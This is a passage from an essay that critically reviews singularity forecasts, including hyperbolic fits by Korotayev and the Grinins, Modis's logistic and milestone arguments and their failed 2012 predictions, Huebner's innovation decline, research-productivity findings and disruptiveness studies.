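2. AI does more and more of the research. The generation time shrinks, and the relative growth rate climbs.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. AI again improves exponentially, but much faster than before.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and the whole curve turns out to be logistic.

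This sequence includes both disputed futures, one after the other. It also separates two events that Korotayev treats as one. Fitting a hyperbola while the generation time was shrinking would give a singularity date close to when it stopped shrinking. The inflection point would come later, as AI approached the ceiling.

The higher the ceiling, the longer the delay. In the example with three-month doublings, the singularity date is year 4. If speed then follows a logistic curve, the inflection point comes in about year 8 with a ceiling a million times the starting speed, and in about year 13 with a ceiling a trillion times the starting speed. So even if growth does turn out to be logistic, enormous change can come before it slows.

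Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The energy of the Sun sets another limit, since reaching other stars would take a very long time. Silicon chips and neural networks might level off well below what physics allows. Progress could also stop much sooner because the training data lack important information, or because the first systems have flaws that they cannot overcome. The theorem does not show which of these limits would come first, so the logistic slowdown could come after a modest improvement or a vast one.

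Progress along a curve can also speed up without the curve changing shape. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast but left the curve's shape unchanged, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

### Collapse, stability or greater complexity

Other writers who accept the hyperbola do not think that it points to a single outcome. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, calls the singularity a "polyfurcation", a point at which history can branch in several directions. He describes three:

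- Civilization breaks down, and in the end the Earth becomes as lifeless as the Moon.
- Society stabilizes at about its present complexity, which he thinks would only postpone a collapse.
- Complexity rises to a new level, and intelligence begins to shape events beyond the Earth.

Nazaretyan argues that the outcome depends on the "techno-humanitarian balance". The more powerful a society's technology, the better its culture must be at restraining violence and recklessness. He expresses a society's internal stability as the quality of its cultural restraints divided by its technological power. If technology advances and the restraints do not, the society becomes more likely to destroy itself, though better technology also protects it from outside dangers such as droughts and earthquakes.

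As evidence that restraints had improved, Nazaretyan compared the number of killings with the size of the population. Between 2000 and 2010, war, political repression and crime killed about half a million people a year out of nearly seven billion, or roughly 7 in every 100,000. He considered this the lowest rate in history, although weapons had never been more powerful. He thought things had become worse since 2011, and that his earlier estimate of a 50% chance of surviving the century had become too optimistic.

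Nazaretyan's fraction has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate how likely each branch is. Korotayev also disputes Nazaretyan's claim that several researchers had extended the curve and agreed on a singularity around the middle of the century. He replies that two of the three researchers Nazaretyan names, Kurzweil and the economist Graeme Snooks, made no such calculation, and that the third, Panov, got 2004.

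Nazaretyan is more convincing when he says that earlier crises could have ended differently. On Earth, each one led to greater complexity, but if one had ended in collapse, nobody would be here to study the pattern. A long record of survival is therefore weak evidence that the next crisis will end well. It is also weak evidence for Korotayev's orderly slowdown, which assumes that civilization will survive the break.

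### What might come after the singularity

Panov's *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* also treats the singularity as a crisis that a civilization has to overcome. He expects development to continue afterwards in an intensive phase, and suggests that civilizations which reach this phase may be especially inclined to communicate with others in the galaxy. Korotayev notes that Panov began to study the slowdown of science and technology soon after calculating his singularity date of 2004.

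In a later essay, *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, Panov, LePoire and colleagues place the question in the history of the universe. After the Big Bang, new structures appeared more and more slowly, from particles and atoms to galaxies, stars and planets. Life then began a second period, in which change sped up. They argue that the acceleration must end within a few decades, or that the world has already entered a "zone of singularity". They ask whether a third period will follow, "perhaps" another slowdown.

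Panov and colleagues leave the question open but think the answer may depend on AI. If AI surpasses people in every respect and can develop by itself, it might continue evolution without them. Otherwise, people and AI might evolve together as a single system. Korotayev is one of the four authors, but his own paper is much less cautious and forecasts a systematic slowdown.

### A slowdown postponed to 2100

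Korotayev also co-wrote a forecast with the Grinins that conflicts with his own. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* divides the last 40,000 years into four stages of production: hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, industry, and the present "scientific-cybernetic" stage. Each stage has six phases, and the start of each phase counts as a technological turning point. A hyperbola fitted to the turning points observed so far has its singularity in 2018.

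The three authors believe that each phase takes up a similar share of every stage, so they use those shares to forecast the remaining phases. The first phase, for example, lasts between 28% and 33% of the stage. In the present stage it ran from about 1955 to 1995, so the stage should last between 121 and 143 years and end between 2076 and 2098. They put the end at 2090. When they add the forecast phases to the data and fit the hyperbola again, the singularity moves from 2018 to 2106.

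On this view, technological progress has been slow since the 1990s and will remain so until the mid-2030s or early 2040s. It will then speed up again, led by medicine, robotics and biotechnology. The authors expect ageing populations to drive this acceleration, because worker shortages and pension costs will make governments and companies invest in better health and automation. They expect ageing to slow progress towards the end of the century. Older people tend to be less interested in new products and slower to learn new skills, and by then world population will have stopped growing. They see an early example in Japan, where an ageing population has accompanied decades of weak growth.

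The date of 2106 is not independent evidence for any of this. The later turning points come from the theory itself, so the fit mostly repeats the theory's forecast, and the theory rests on only three completed stages. Adding a few future dates moved the estimated singularity by 88 years because t* depends heavily on the last turning points in the list.

Korotayev's own paper treats the slowdown since the 1970s as the beginning of a long-term decline, but in this forecast he and the Grinins call it a normal fluctuation, necessary for the rapid growth to follow. Their timetable would be wrong if technological progress accelerated well before the mid-2030s, and if it accelerated when they expect but kept accelerating for decades, that would contradict the claim that the singularity of the late 2020s marks an inflection point.

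## Modis's case that all growth is logistic

Modis expects a slowdown too, but his argument does not depend on a singularity date. He holds that all real growth follows a logistic curve, and therefore that every exponential trend must be the early part of one. He also fits a logistic curve to his own set of milestones and finds its midpoint at about the present.

### The law of natural growth

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes the logistic law as growth proportional both to the amount already achieved and to the amount still to come. Rabbits in a fenced field, epidemics, rumours and sales of a new product can all follow it. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a hostile review of Kurzweil's book, Modis had accused Kurzweil of relying on a mathematical function instead of a natural law. He argued that even an explosion begins, peaks and dies away, and that its cumulative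 total traces an S-curve.

Modis is right that nothing grows exponentially for ever, and Kurzweil agrees. But growth can end without following a logistic curve. The logistic equation assumes that the relative growth rate falls linearly as the quantity approaches its ceiling. World population will probably peak and then decline instead of levelling off, and world output has shown no ceiling. Whether a trend is logistic therefore has to be established case by case.

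In the review, Modis also offers an explanation for Kurzweil's doubly exponential curve. Computing per dollar is performance divided by price, and Modis thinks each follows its own logistic. If performance grows at a steady rate a while price falls along an upside-down logistic, slowly at first and later by a steady percentage b each year, the growth rate of the ratio climbs from a to a + b and then levels off. For a while this would look like Kurzweil's second level of growth. It would also fit the later figures for computing, which kept growing exponentially but fell behind his schedule.

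### How much growth remains after the "knee"

If every exponential is an unfinished logistic, each has a ceiling. To work out how far away it is, Modis starts from the point where the exponential and logistic curves visibly separate.

A logistic with ceiling K and midpoint m is X = K/(1 + e^(-a(t - m))). Long before the midpoint, it almost coincides with the exponential K · e^(a(t - m)). Let u stand for e^(a(t - m)). The exponential is then Ku and the logistic is Ku/(1 + u), so the exponential is larger by a factor of 1 + u, an excess of u. The logistic has reached a share p = u/(1 + u) of its ceiling. Solving for u gives

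excess = p/(1 - p)

At p = 13%, the excess is 0.13/0.87, or 15%. (Modis tabulates the same figures but calls them fractions of the ceiling. They are fractions of the logistic's current level.)

He then reinterprets Kurzweil's "knee" as the moment when growth that still looks exponential begins to have a serious impact on society. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis puts this moment between 10% and 13% of the ceiling. He argues that past 13% people would notice the 15% gap between the logistic and exponential curves, while a process below 10% is too fragile to matter much, like a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. From the knee, growth can only increase seven- to tenfold before it reaches the ceiling.

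He supports this with three examples, whose figures changed between the review and the 2012 chapter.

| Process | Knee as a share of the ceiling, 2006 | Knee as a share of the ceiling, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 8% or 28% | 8% |
| US oil output to date | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per chip | 3% | 12.5% |

The lowest figure for 2012 is 7%, so Modis concludes that growth after the knee is at most 14-fold. In 2006 he had allowed almost 100-fold growth. The chip figures come from Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who at first expected five more doublings, a 32-fold increase in the number of transistors, and later three, an 8-fold increase. Modis took the chips of the day as the knee both times. The population figures depend on whether the population explosion is dated from the seventeenth century or from 1950.

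### Why an exponential fit cannot locate the ceiling

The formula for the excess works against Modis as soon as one applies it to smaller shares of the ceiling.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Excess of the exponential over the logistic | Growth still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |
| 13% | 15% | 8-fold |
| 10% | 11% | 10-fold |
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000-fold |
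| 0.001% | 0.001% | 100,000-fold |

No real data are precise enough to distinguish the last three rows. If a trend still looks exponential, it has probably not passed 13% of its ceiling, so at least an eightfold increase remains. Modis needs a maximum for the remaining growth, but comparing the curves gives only this minimum.

The argument for the maximum therefore rests entirely on the seedling example. But a giant sequoia that has reached 5% of its final height is about four metres tall and safe from rabbits. Its actual size protects it, regardless of how tall it will become. The effects of a technology also depend on its actual size. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil compares two stretches of the internet's growth. When the network grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When it grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve had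 the same shape, but the effects on the world were far greater.

Modis's own chapter contains a counterexample to his rule. He fits a logistic to world population since the time of Christ and gets a ceiling of 1,750 billion people around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. He admits this may seem absurd, but cites a calculation that the Earth could support a trillion. He says population has reached 23% of this ceiling, although six billion is only about 0.3% of it. By his rule, a process at 0.3% of its ceiling cannot have had a serious impact on society, yet population growth plainly had one by 2000.

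Eden, Moor and colleagues printed two replies to the chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*. Vernor Vinge answered that the important question is whether progress will reach the level of computing and software needed for superhuman intelligence. Depending on how far away that level is, an eightfold increase could be enough or a millionfold increase could fall short. Kurzweil complained that he had already made the same point about S-curves, and argued that the physics of computation leaves room for a further trillions-fold improvement. That figure is only an upper limit, but it comes from an argument about computers, whereas Modis's 14-fold limit comes from oil, population and a guess about chips.

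### A bell curve through the milestones

Modis's second argument uses his list of milestones. In his 2002 article, he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones on his list are equally important, so he could measure the complexity each one adds as a constant divided by the time until the next.

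He plotted these values against each milestone's number and fitted two curves, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that gives the slope of a logistic. The bell-shaped curve rises almost exponentially, peaks at the logistic's midpoint and falls symmetrically. Its peak came at milestone number 27.89, just before the internet (number 28). He dated the peak to about 1990.

Modis reported a confidence level of 70% for the logistic and 30% for the exponential. Each percentage is the chance of a misfit at least as large as the actual one if that curve were right, not the chance that the curve is right, so neither curve failed the test. The logistic has one more constant than the exponential, and its total misfit was clearly smaller, at 20.2 against 28.3. That would be good evidence for the logistic if the error estimates were reliable.

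But the difference depends heavily on the gap between the transistor and the next milestone. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis writes that the two curves fit about equally well except at this latest point, where the exponential gives 29 years and his list has 45. The recent milestones came only from his own list, so he could not measure their error and assigned them an average error. In the 2006 review, Modis himself wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

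The forecasts changed as follows.

| Published | Milestones fitted | Peak of the curve | Next milestones due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 28, from the Big Bang to the internet | Number 27.89 | 2038 and 2083 |
| 2012 and 2022 | The same 28 | The same | 2033 and 2078 |
| 2025 | 14, from the use of fire to AI | Number 13.7 or 13.8 | 2050 to 2052, then 2085 to 2092 |
| 2026 | The same 14 | Number 13.7 | About 2050 |

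In the first revision, Modis counted the gaps from 1995, the date of the internet, instead of 2000, which changed nothing of substance. Under his exponential, five milestones would have occurred by 2021, the first in about 2009. In the 2012 chapter he added that it would bring a milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. Nothing of the kind has happened, so his exponential is certainly wrong as a forecast. Every other curve that bends less sharply than his logistic is still possible, including a constant pace.

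The 2025 fit, in Modis's paper on complexity after AI, has the same weakness as the first. In both fits, the peak falls just before the last milestone on the list. When Modis added a milestone 28 years after the internet, the peak moved later, and the internet, which had been at the top of the curve, is now on its rising side.

The decline lies entirely in the future part of the curve. In the list that Modis published in May 2026, none of the 13 gaps is longer than the one before it, and the latest, from the internet to AI, is the shortest. The curve bends because the gaps have been shrinking less sharply. On the 2025 dates, each gap until the middle of the twentieth century was on average about 40% as long as the one before. The next gap was 80% as long as the one before, and the latest was 64%. Two gaps are weak evidence that the acceleration is slowing, and they show no fall in the pace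 itself.

Modis found some support in a list of 13 "critical transitions" by the researcher Richard Coren. A logistic curve fitted to the list has its midpoint around 1860. Modis said this agreed exceptionally well with 1990, given how few events the list has, but he conceded that the agreement must be partly luck. If the midpoint was in 1860, however, the slowdown began before the car, the aeroplane and the computer were invented.

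### Who decides what counts

The test of the exponential depends on Modis's judgement that nothing between 1995 and 2023 was important enough to count as a milestone. In 2012 an acquaintance told him he should have included Facebook. Modis asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. Yet the last entry on his 2025 list, dated 2023, is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media". He says he dates a milestone to when society began to feel its effects. By that rule, social media belongs more than a decade earlier, close to the first date the exponential predicted.

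AI also came ten years before 2033, the date in Modis's logistic forecast. It followed the internet by 28 years, compared with 38 on the logistic curve and 13 on the exponential. The logistic forecast was closer, but a milestone in 2009 would have made the exponential look right and the logistic badly wrong.

Modis did try to make the choice of events less personal. He emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences, and he combined lists by Carl Sagan, Paul Boyer and ChatGPT with one he had made with a colleague. This gave him 128 events, which he grouped into 14 clusters. He also made a second fit using only events that appeared at least twice, and the forecasts barely changed. But of the laureates he names as contributors to the new list, only John Walker and Peter Ratcliffe answered his email, and each suggested just one or two additions after seeing his list. Sagan's calendar and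 Boyer's list date from before 2002, so neither could have helped to decide whether AI or anything else since 1995 belongs on the list.

Modis defends his list of milestones by arguing that people recognize the greatest ones at once, as they did with the internet and AI. He also says his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, too short a period for a major event to have been forgotten. This is a better response to the worry about forgotten events than to the worry about recent ones. It also means that a curve with three adjustable constants depends mostly on about six points.

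In an afterthought to the 2012 chapter, Modis asks whether there has been any acceleration at all, since fading memory by itself "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". He later recalled that he got the passage published despite the editor's vehement objections. If fading memory does explain the pattern, neither the exponential nor the bell curve fitted to that pattern has a basis.

### Slower growth or actual decline

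In 2002 Modis, like Korotayev, forecast that complexity would keep growing at a falling rate. He later forecast that complexity itself will decline, using the same curve but renaming its quantities. He now uses "complexity" for the amount that each milestone adds, and likens the accumulated total to entropy, a measure of disorder or of the information needed to describe a system.

His reason is an analogy with cream mixing into coffee. When the cream sits on top, the cup is orderly and easy to describe. Once they have mixed completely, disorder, or entropy, is at its maximum, but the cup is again easy to describe. Halfway through, when the cream forms swirls and tendrils, a full description would be very long. Entropy rises throughout, fastest in the middle, while complexity rises and then falls. Modis therefore proposes that complexity is the rate at which entropy increases, C = dS/dt.

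The coffee cup is a closed system, but the Earth receives energy from the Sun and sheds heat into space, and Modis himself calls the world of his milestones an open system. He also concedes that the equation does not hold in general, since it would give every system in equilibrium a complexity of zero. Even for a closed system, the analogy implies only that complexity must eventually fall. The early twenty-first-century date for the peak comes only from his fit to the milestones.

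The new name matters because Modis bases practical advice on it. He argues that people have thrived while complexity was increasing and will probably do less well as it falls, so society should try to flatten the curve. He sees minimalism, slow living and the "degrowth" movement as unwitting attempts to do this. Under the 2002 definition, total complexity would still be increasing, so there would be no decline to worry about.

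He also offers population as a possible cause. On his fitted curve, the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his peak in complexity, and a newborn takes roughly 25 years to grow up and contribute. He does not call this proof. Any two bell curves have some lag between their peaks, and a single lag is easy to explain afterwards. Taken literally, the idea implies that eight billion people would stop producing anything new once their number stopped growing, but in Kremer's model people keep having ideas even if the population stays the same size.

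The choice of which quantity to fit can determine the forecast. Modis (2007) fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's revenue and another to its accumulated total, and found the forecasts "dramatically different". The first has revenue levelling off, while the second has it falling back towards zero. He preferred the second, unless the company changed so much that it became a different species. Microsoft's revenue has since grown more than fivefold, from $51 billion in 2007 to $282 billion in 2025, partly because it did move into a new business, cloud computing. Modis also fits the accumulated total for milestones, which guarantees a forecast in which their pace falls. A logistic fitted to the pace would have it level off at its highest value.

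### His 2012 forecasts against the record

The 2012 chapter applied the logistic to trends with good official data, and enough time has passed to check four of them.

Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow at most eightfold and reach a ceiling in the late 2020s. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Moore's Law (Transistors per Microprocessor), 1971-2022* gives 2.6 billion for an Intel processor of 2011, so the ceiling would be about 21 billion. Our World in Data (2024) gives 58.2 billion for 2021, after the count had doubled every 2.03 years for fifty years. Nvidia's Vera processor has 227 billion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA To Dominate The AI Markets With Its Rubin Platform*, or 87 times the 2011 figure.

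Manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon in one package, which makes the newest transistor counts less comparable with older ones. NVIDIA builds its Rubin graphics processor, with 336 billion transistors, from two such pieces. Even half of that count is eight times Modis's ceiling. Kurzweil replied that transistors per chip are the wrong measure because one technology can level off while computing per dollar keeps improving, though in this case transistors per chip did not level off.

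Modis also declared that the rapid growth of internet use was over. He thought the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population and that the European Union would stay near 67%. Elsewhere, he expected use to rise from 18% to 33% within ten years and then pause until poorer countries had built the necessary networks and schools. Use is now above 90% in both the United States and the European Union. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that about 6 billion people were online in 2025, which implies roughly 70% of people outside the United States and the European Union. That is more than twice the level at which Modis expected a pause. The pause never came, and mobile phones brought the internet to many places long before they had the infrastructure he thought necessary.

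US oil was his best example, because total output since 1859 had followed a logistic closely for more than a century. After the midpoint of such a curve, the amount produced each year should keep falling. It did fall for most of the period from 1970 to 2008, to 5 million barrels a day. Then drillers learned to extract oil from shale, which reversed the decline and made the forecast wrong. By 2024 output had reached a record of about 13 million barrels a day, according to the US Energy Information Administration, which also supplied Modis's data.

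Modis also found that a logistic fitted US GDP three times better than an exponential, and he predicted that growth would keep slowing from 2013. Figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, his own source, show that growth after inflation averaged about 1.8% a year from 2000 to 2013 and 2.4% from 2013 to 2024. The economy also added more dollars a year in the second period, whereas a logistic past its midpoint would have added fewer. He was right that an exponential fits badly, because an exponential grows at a constant rate and US growth averaged well over 3% in the second half of the twentieth century. But he took a falling relative growth rate, the weakest kind of slowdown, as evidence of a ceiling.

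All four of Modis's forecasts were too low. Kurzweil fairly objected that GDP and the number of internet users do not measure information technology, but the forecasts were wrong even for the trends Modis chose. Three of the four failed because people found a new way to keep growth going. Modis knew that one S-curve can follow another, but he argued that a slow period must separate them, and none appeared for chips or the internet.

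### Can societies rein in runaway trends?

Another reason Modis doubts a singularity is that he thinks societies control dangerous trends without anyone planning it, much as a body keeps its temperature steady.

Modis's main example is car accidents. Deaths on American roads rose steeply until the mid-1920s, when they reached about 24 a year per 100,000 people. They then fluctuated around that level for half a century, even though the number of cars, their speed and the traffic laws changed greatly. He concludes that Americans unconsciously tolerated a certain number of deaths as a consequence of driving and demanded action whenever the number rose above it. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s coincided with one such peak, and Modis writes that someone else would have spoken up if Nader had not.

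Modis fitted a logistic to American AIDS data up to 1988 and forecast that the disease would level off at 2.3% of all deaths, when others feared a catastrophe. The method was a real success here, as the figures followed his curve until 1995, after which better drugs brought deaths down. He also notes that nuclear power's share of world energy grew much faster in the 1970s than the shares of coal, oil and gas had at the same stage, and suggests that environmentalists were reacting to this speed more than to nuclear power itself. His last case is the slowdown in population growth, which he attributes to richer people having things they would rather do than raise children.

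These cases show that some alarming trends stop without a central plan, but they are much weaker evidence for a general mechanism. Modis treats successful campaigners as instruments of the hidden balance, and if nobody campaigns, he can credit the balance directly, so it is hard to imagine a result that would count against him. The supposed balance on the roads did not last either, as the death rate has fallen to about half its old level. Modis attributed the start of this fall to the switch from cars to planes, but Americans now drive about twice as many miles as in 1980, so driving must have become much safer.

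He also chose cases that turned out fairly well. AIDS levelled off at 2.3% of deaths in the United States, but in Botswana about a quarter of adults had HIV around 2000. His chart of energy sources shows coal holding its share of the market for decades after it should have declined, despite its pollution. A balance can also settle at a terrible level, as it did on American roads, where tens of thousands of people died each year for two generations.

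Recent decisions by AI companies to slow some of their own work may resemble Modis's examples, but they are deliberate, and his mechanism is supposed to be unconscious. The speed of the trend matters more, because a society that corrects itself only after the damage is obvious needs time to notice it, and the acceleration Kurzweil predicts would not leave enough. Road deaths took a quarter of a century to level off, and population growth took longer.

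## Whether a succession of S-curves must itself level off

Kurzweil and Modis agree that each individual technology follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. They disagree about the envelope, the overall curve formed by successive S-curves. Kurzweil expects new S-curves to keep replacing old ones, while Modis thinks the envelope is itself a larger S-curve.

### What the steps add up to

Suppose a quantity starts at 1, and each new technology raises it by one step along its own S-curve. The shape of the envelope then depends on how large the steps are and how quickly they follow one another.

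| S-curves completed | Level with equal steps | Level with doubling steps | Level with steps that double, then halve | Year, at equal intervals | Year, at halving intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 30 | 70 |
| 4 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 40 | 75 |
| 5 | 21 | 32 | 24 | 50 | 77.5 |
| 6 | 25 | 64 | 28 | 60 | 78.8 |
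| 7 | 29 | 128 | 30 | 70 | 79.4 |
| 8 | 33 | 256 | 31 | 80 | 79.7 |

Steps of equal size at equal intervals trace a straight line, and steps that keep doubling in size at equal intervals trace an exponential. If the steps keep doubling while the intervals between them keep halving, the curve follows the hyperbola 80/(80 - t), which reaches infinity in year 80. If the steps double for a while and then halve, at equal intervals, they trace a larger S-curve with a ceiling of 32.

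Every technology in the table saturates, but only one of the four envelopes does. That each technology saturates implies only that growth stops if no successor arrives. The envelope has a ceiling if all the steps add up to a finite total. Shrinking steps don't guarantee this, because the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on eventually exceeds any limit.

The exponential and the larger S-curve are identical until the level reaches 16, half the S-curve's eventual ceiling. Someone who had watched four successive technologies could not have told which of the two curves overall growth was following. Kurzweil's five generations of computing hardware are therefore weak evidence that the sequence will continue.

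### Modis's larger S-curve

Modis writes that Kurzweil seems unaware that S-curves have a "fractal aspect", with small ones nested inside larger ones that also saturate. In his two examples, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries and Italy built its railways in three waves, and both totals followed a logistic curve. But only about 80 elements have stable forms and Italy has only so much land, whereas technology as a whole has no such obvious limit.

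The fractal idea also makes a final ceiling harder to identify. If every S-curve belongs to a larger one, the envelope does too, and its levelling off may be only a pause. Modis thought a new sequence of S-curves might begin in computing around 2030.

Modis also offers a way to estimate how close an envelope is to its ceiling. In his construction, the component S-curves last longest in the middle of the envelope and get shorter towards both ends. Once they have shrunk to 30% of their greatest length, the envelope has reached about 87% of its ceiling. He imagines a worker at a computer manufacturer who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to, and concludes that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

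Kurzweil would take the same observation as a sign of acceleration. As the table shows, shorter intervals produce a hyperbola if the steps keep growing. The worker would also need to know whether the improvement from one computer to the next was growing or shrinking.

Modis applied his method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before a new version replaced it, and the next two versions lasted, or seemed likely to last, just over half as long. He concluded that the technology was between 69% and 80% exhausted. But Windows 10, released in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP.

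### More researchers for the same growth

If good successors are becoming rarer, finding them should take more research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tests this by measuring research productivity, defined as the relative growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on a problem.

Moore's law is Bloom and colleagues' best-known example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has halved about once a decade. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern across various industries, products and firms.

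In Charles Jones's equation for technology, the relative growth rate is proportional to N/A^β, where N is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Steady growth therefore requires N to rise in proportion to A^β. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling took roughly 15% more researchers than the one before, which implies a β of about 0.2. With the value of 3 that Jones and his colleagues estimated for the US economy, each doubling would take eight times as many researchers as the last.

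Research on chips has therefore been unusually rewarding. If the number of chip researchers stopped growing, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the one before, and the next ten doublings would take 40 years instead of 20. The transistor count would eventually grow in proportion to t^5, where t is time, so it would still rise by more each year. Growth would slow only in the weakest of the four senses, because only its relative rate would fall.

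The decline in research productivity also sounds worse than it is, because the measure uses percentage growth. A doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip, while a recent one adds billions, so each researcher achieves far more in absolute terms than before. Percentages are still the right measure for testing Kurzweil's prediction of a constant or rising relative growth rate. The exponential growth he describes has depended on a research workforce that also grew exponentially, which cannot continue indefinitely unless AI does more of the work.

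### Did innovation peak in 1873?

The physicist Huebner (2005) argued in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* that the decline began much earlier. He took 7,198 important events since the 1450s from a published history of science and technology and divided each year's count by world population. The curve he fitted to this rate peaked in 1873, and US patents per resident peaked in 1916.

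Huebner modelled the rate of innovation with a modified bell curve, which implies a finite total number of innovations over all time. He called this total the economic limit of technology, meaning everything that people will ever find worth developing. He estimated that the world had reached 85% of this limit in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. He also calculated that by 2024 the rate would fall to three innovations a year per billion people, the highest rate reached in the Dark Ages. He told Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, that this did not mean the Dark Ages would return, because a much larger population would still produce many more innovations.

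Multiplying his formula by population gives the total number of innovations per year, which is just over 20 in 1873, about 40 around 1980 and about 24 in 2024. The absolute rate kept rising for a century after the supposed peak. Innovation per person can fall because ideas become harder to find, even if innovation has no ceiling. The 85% figure comes from the choice of a bell curve, which always has a finite total.

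World population is also a poor measure of how many people are trying to innovate. Huebner concedes that much of the world lives in poor countries with fast-growing populations that contribute little new technology. Modis objects in *Discussion of Huebner Article* that innovators make up a falling share of humanity. Patents per US resident avoid this problem, but their decline did not last. Bailey (2005) reports in *Creative Accounting* that they had halved by 1985 but were back to 75% of their peak by 1999. In 2019 US residents received about 167,000 patents, or roughly 500 per million people, compared with fewer than 400 at the 1916 peak. This rise removes Huebner's second piece of evidence for a lasting decline, though it doesn't prove that people have become more inventive, because changes in patent law and company strategy explain some of it.

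John Smart of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, who expects a singularity between 2040 and 2080, accepted Huebner's result but thought it missed what machines do. He told Adler that innovation was moving "under the hood". Designing a modern car and organizing its supply chain takes an enormous amount of computation, which people no longer recognize as innovation. Huebner replied that anything chroniclers of technology don't notice is probably minor. But the chronicle he used lists 37 events involving space shuttle missions, so its selection also depends on what is easy to see. Smart's idea is plausible, but he gave no way to measure the hidden innovation.

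Modis took a position between them, expecting as much change to come as had already happened. Kurzweil dismissed Huebner's list as arbitrary, though he had drawn his own graph from a list of only 27 milestones. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler suggested tracking specific capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport and the cost of computing. He told Adler that some had grown exponentially and others had not.

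### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Researchers can use citations to judge discoveries without asking a historian to choose the important ones. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents from 1945 to 2010, according to *The Innovation Paradox* (2023).

They used the CD index, which runs from -1 to 1. For each paper, the index looks at later works that cite the paper or its references:

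- A later work that cites the paper but none of its references counts as 1, because the paper seems to have replaced what came before.
- A later work that cites both counts as -1, because the paper seems to have built on earlier work.
- A later work that cites only the references counts as 0.

A paper's score is the average of these values, and the typical score fell for both papers and patents. Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had already found a decline among 2.9 million US patents from 1977 to 2005, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the research.

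In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that the reported decline came from a falling share of papers and patents whose references are missing from the databases. If a paper has no recorded references, later works cannot be recorded as citing them, so the paper automatically scores 1 once anyone cites it. Such records are more common among older papers and patents, but most of the original documents do contain references.

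An earlier version of the study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), gives some reason to suspect this. Its estimates for papers fall by about 0.10 between 1945 and 1950, and only about 0.06 more over the next nine years. Science is unlikely to have changed so abruptly in five years, but missing references in the oldest records could easily produce such a drop.

*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding and lists dozens of studies that support it. In one, Gebhart and Funk applied seven measures to physics papers from 1893 to 2019 and found a decline on six. Another, by Kaltenberg and colleagues, suggests a cause. Inventors tend to produce much more disruptive patents in their twenties than in their sixties and seventies, and the inventor workforce is ageing. The decline is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

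The average can also fall without breakthroughs becoming rarer. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the yearly number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant while the total number grew enormously. This count relies on the same disputed index. If the count is right, breakthroughs have accumulated at a steady rate, so acceleration has ended but there is no sign of a ceiling.

### Patents and their building blocks

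Whether US patents show acceleration depends on what one counts. In the data Bellina and colleagues used, the number of patents grew exponentially after about 1860, and even faster before then, while the number of technological codes grew only linearly until 1980. New kinds of technology thus appeared at a steady pace while the number of ways to combine them grew exponentially. Neither count measures how important the inventions were.

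*On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) describes another way for combination to produce growth without a singularity. In its model, inventors combine existing patents but gradually stop using old ones. In simplified form, the number of patents, N, follows

dN/dt = μ(1 - e^(-γN))^k

where k is the number of patents in each combination, γ measures how quickly old patents become obsolete and μ is the highest possible rate. With k = 2 and few patents, the rate is close to μγ²N², so growth is hyperbolic. As patents accumulate, the term in brackets approaches 1 and the rate settles at μ. The total then grows along a straight line, because the number of patents recent enough to be useful has stopped rising.

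Here, hyperbolic growth ends even though nothing runs out and the total has no upper limit. The actual number of patents has kept growing faster than linearly, so this form of obsolescence cannot be the whole explanation.

### LePoire's nested phases

David LePoire, whom Korotayev quotes in support of a slowdown, combines Kurzweil's acceleration with Modis's larger S-curve. In *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, he divides evolution into three phases:

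| Phase | Began about | Main way of storing and processing information |
|---|---|---|
| Life | 5 billion years ago | Genes |
| Humanity | 5 million years ago | Brains |
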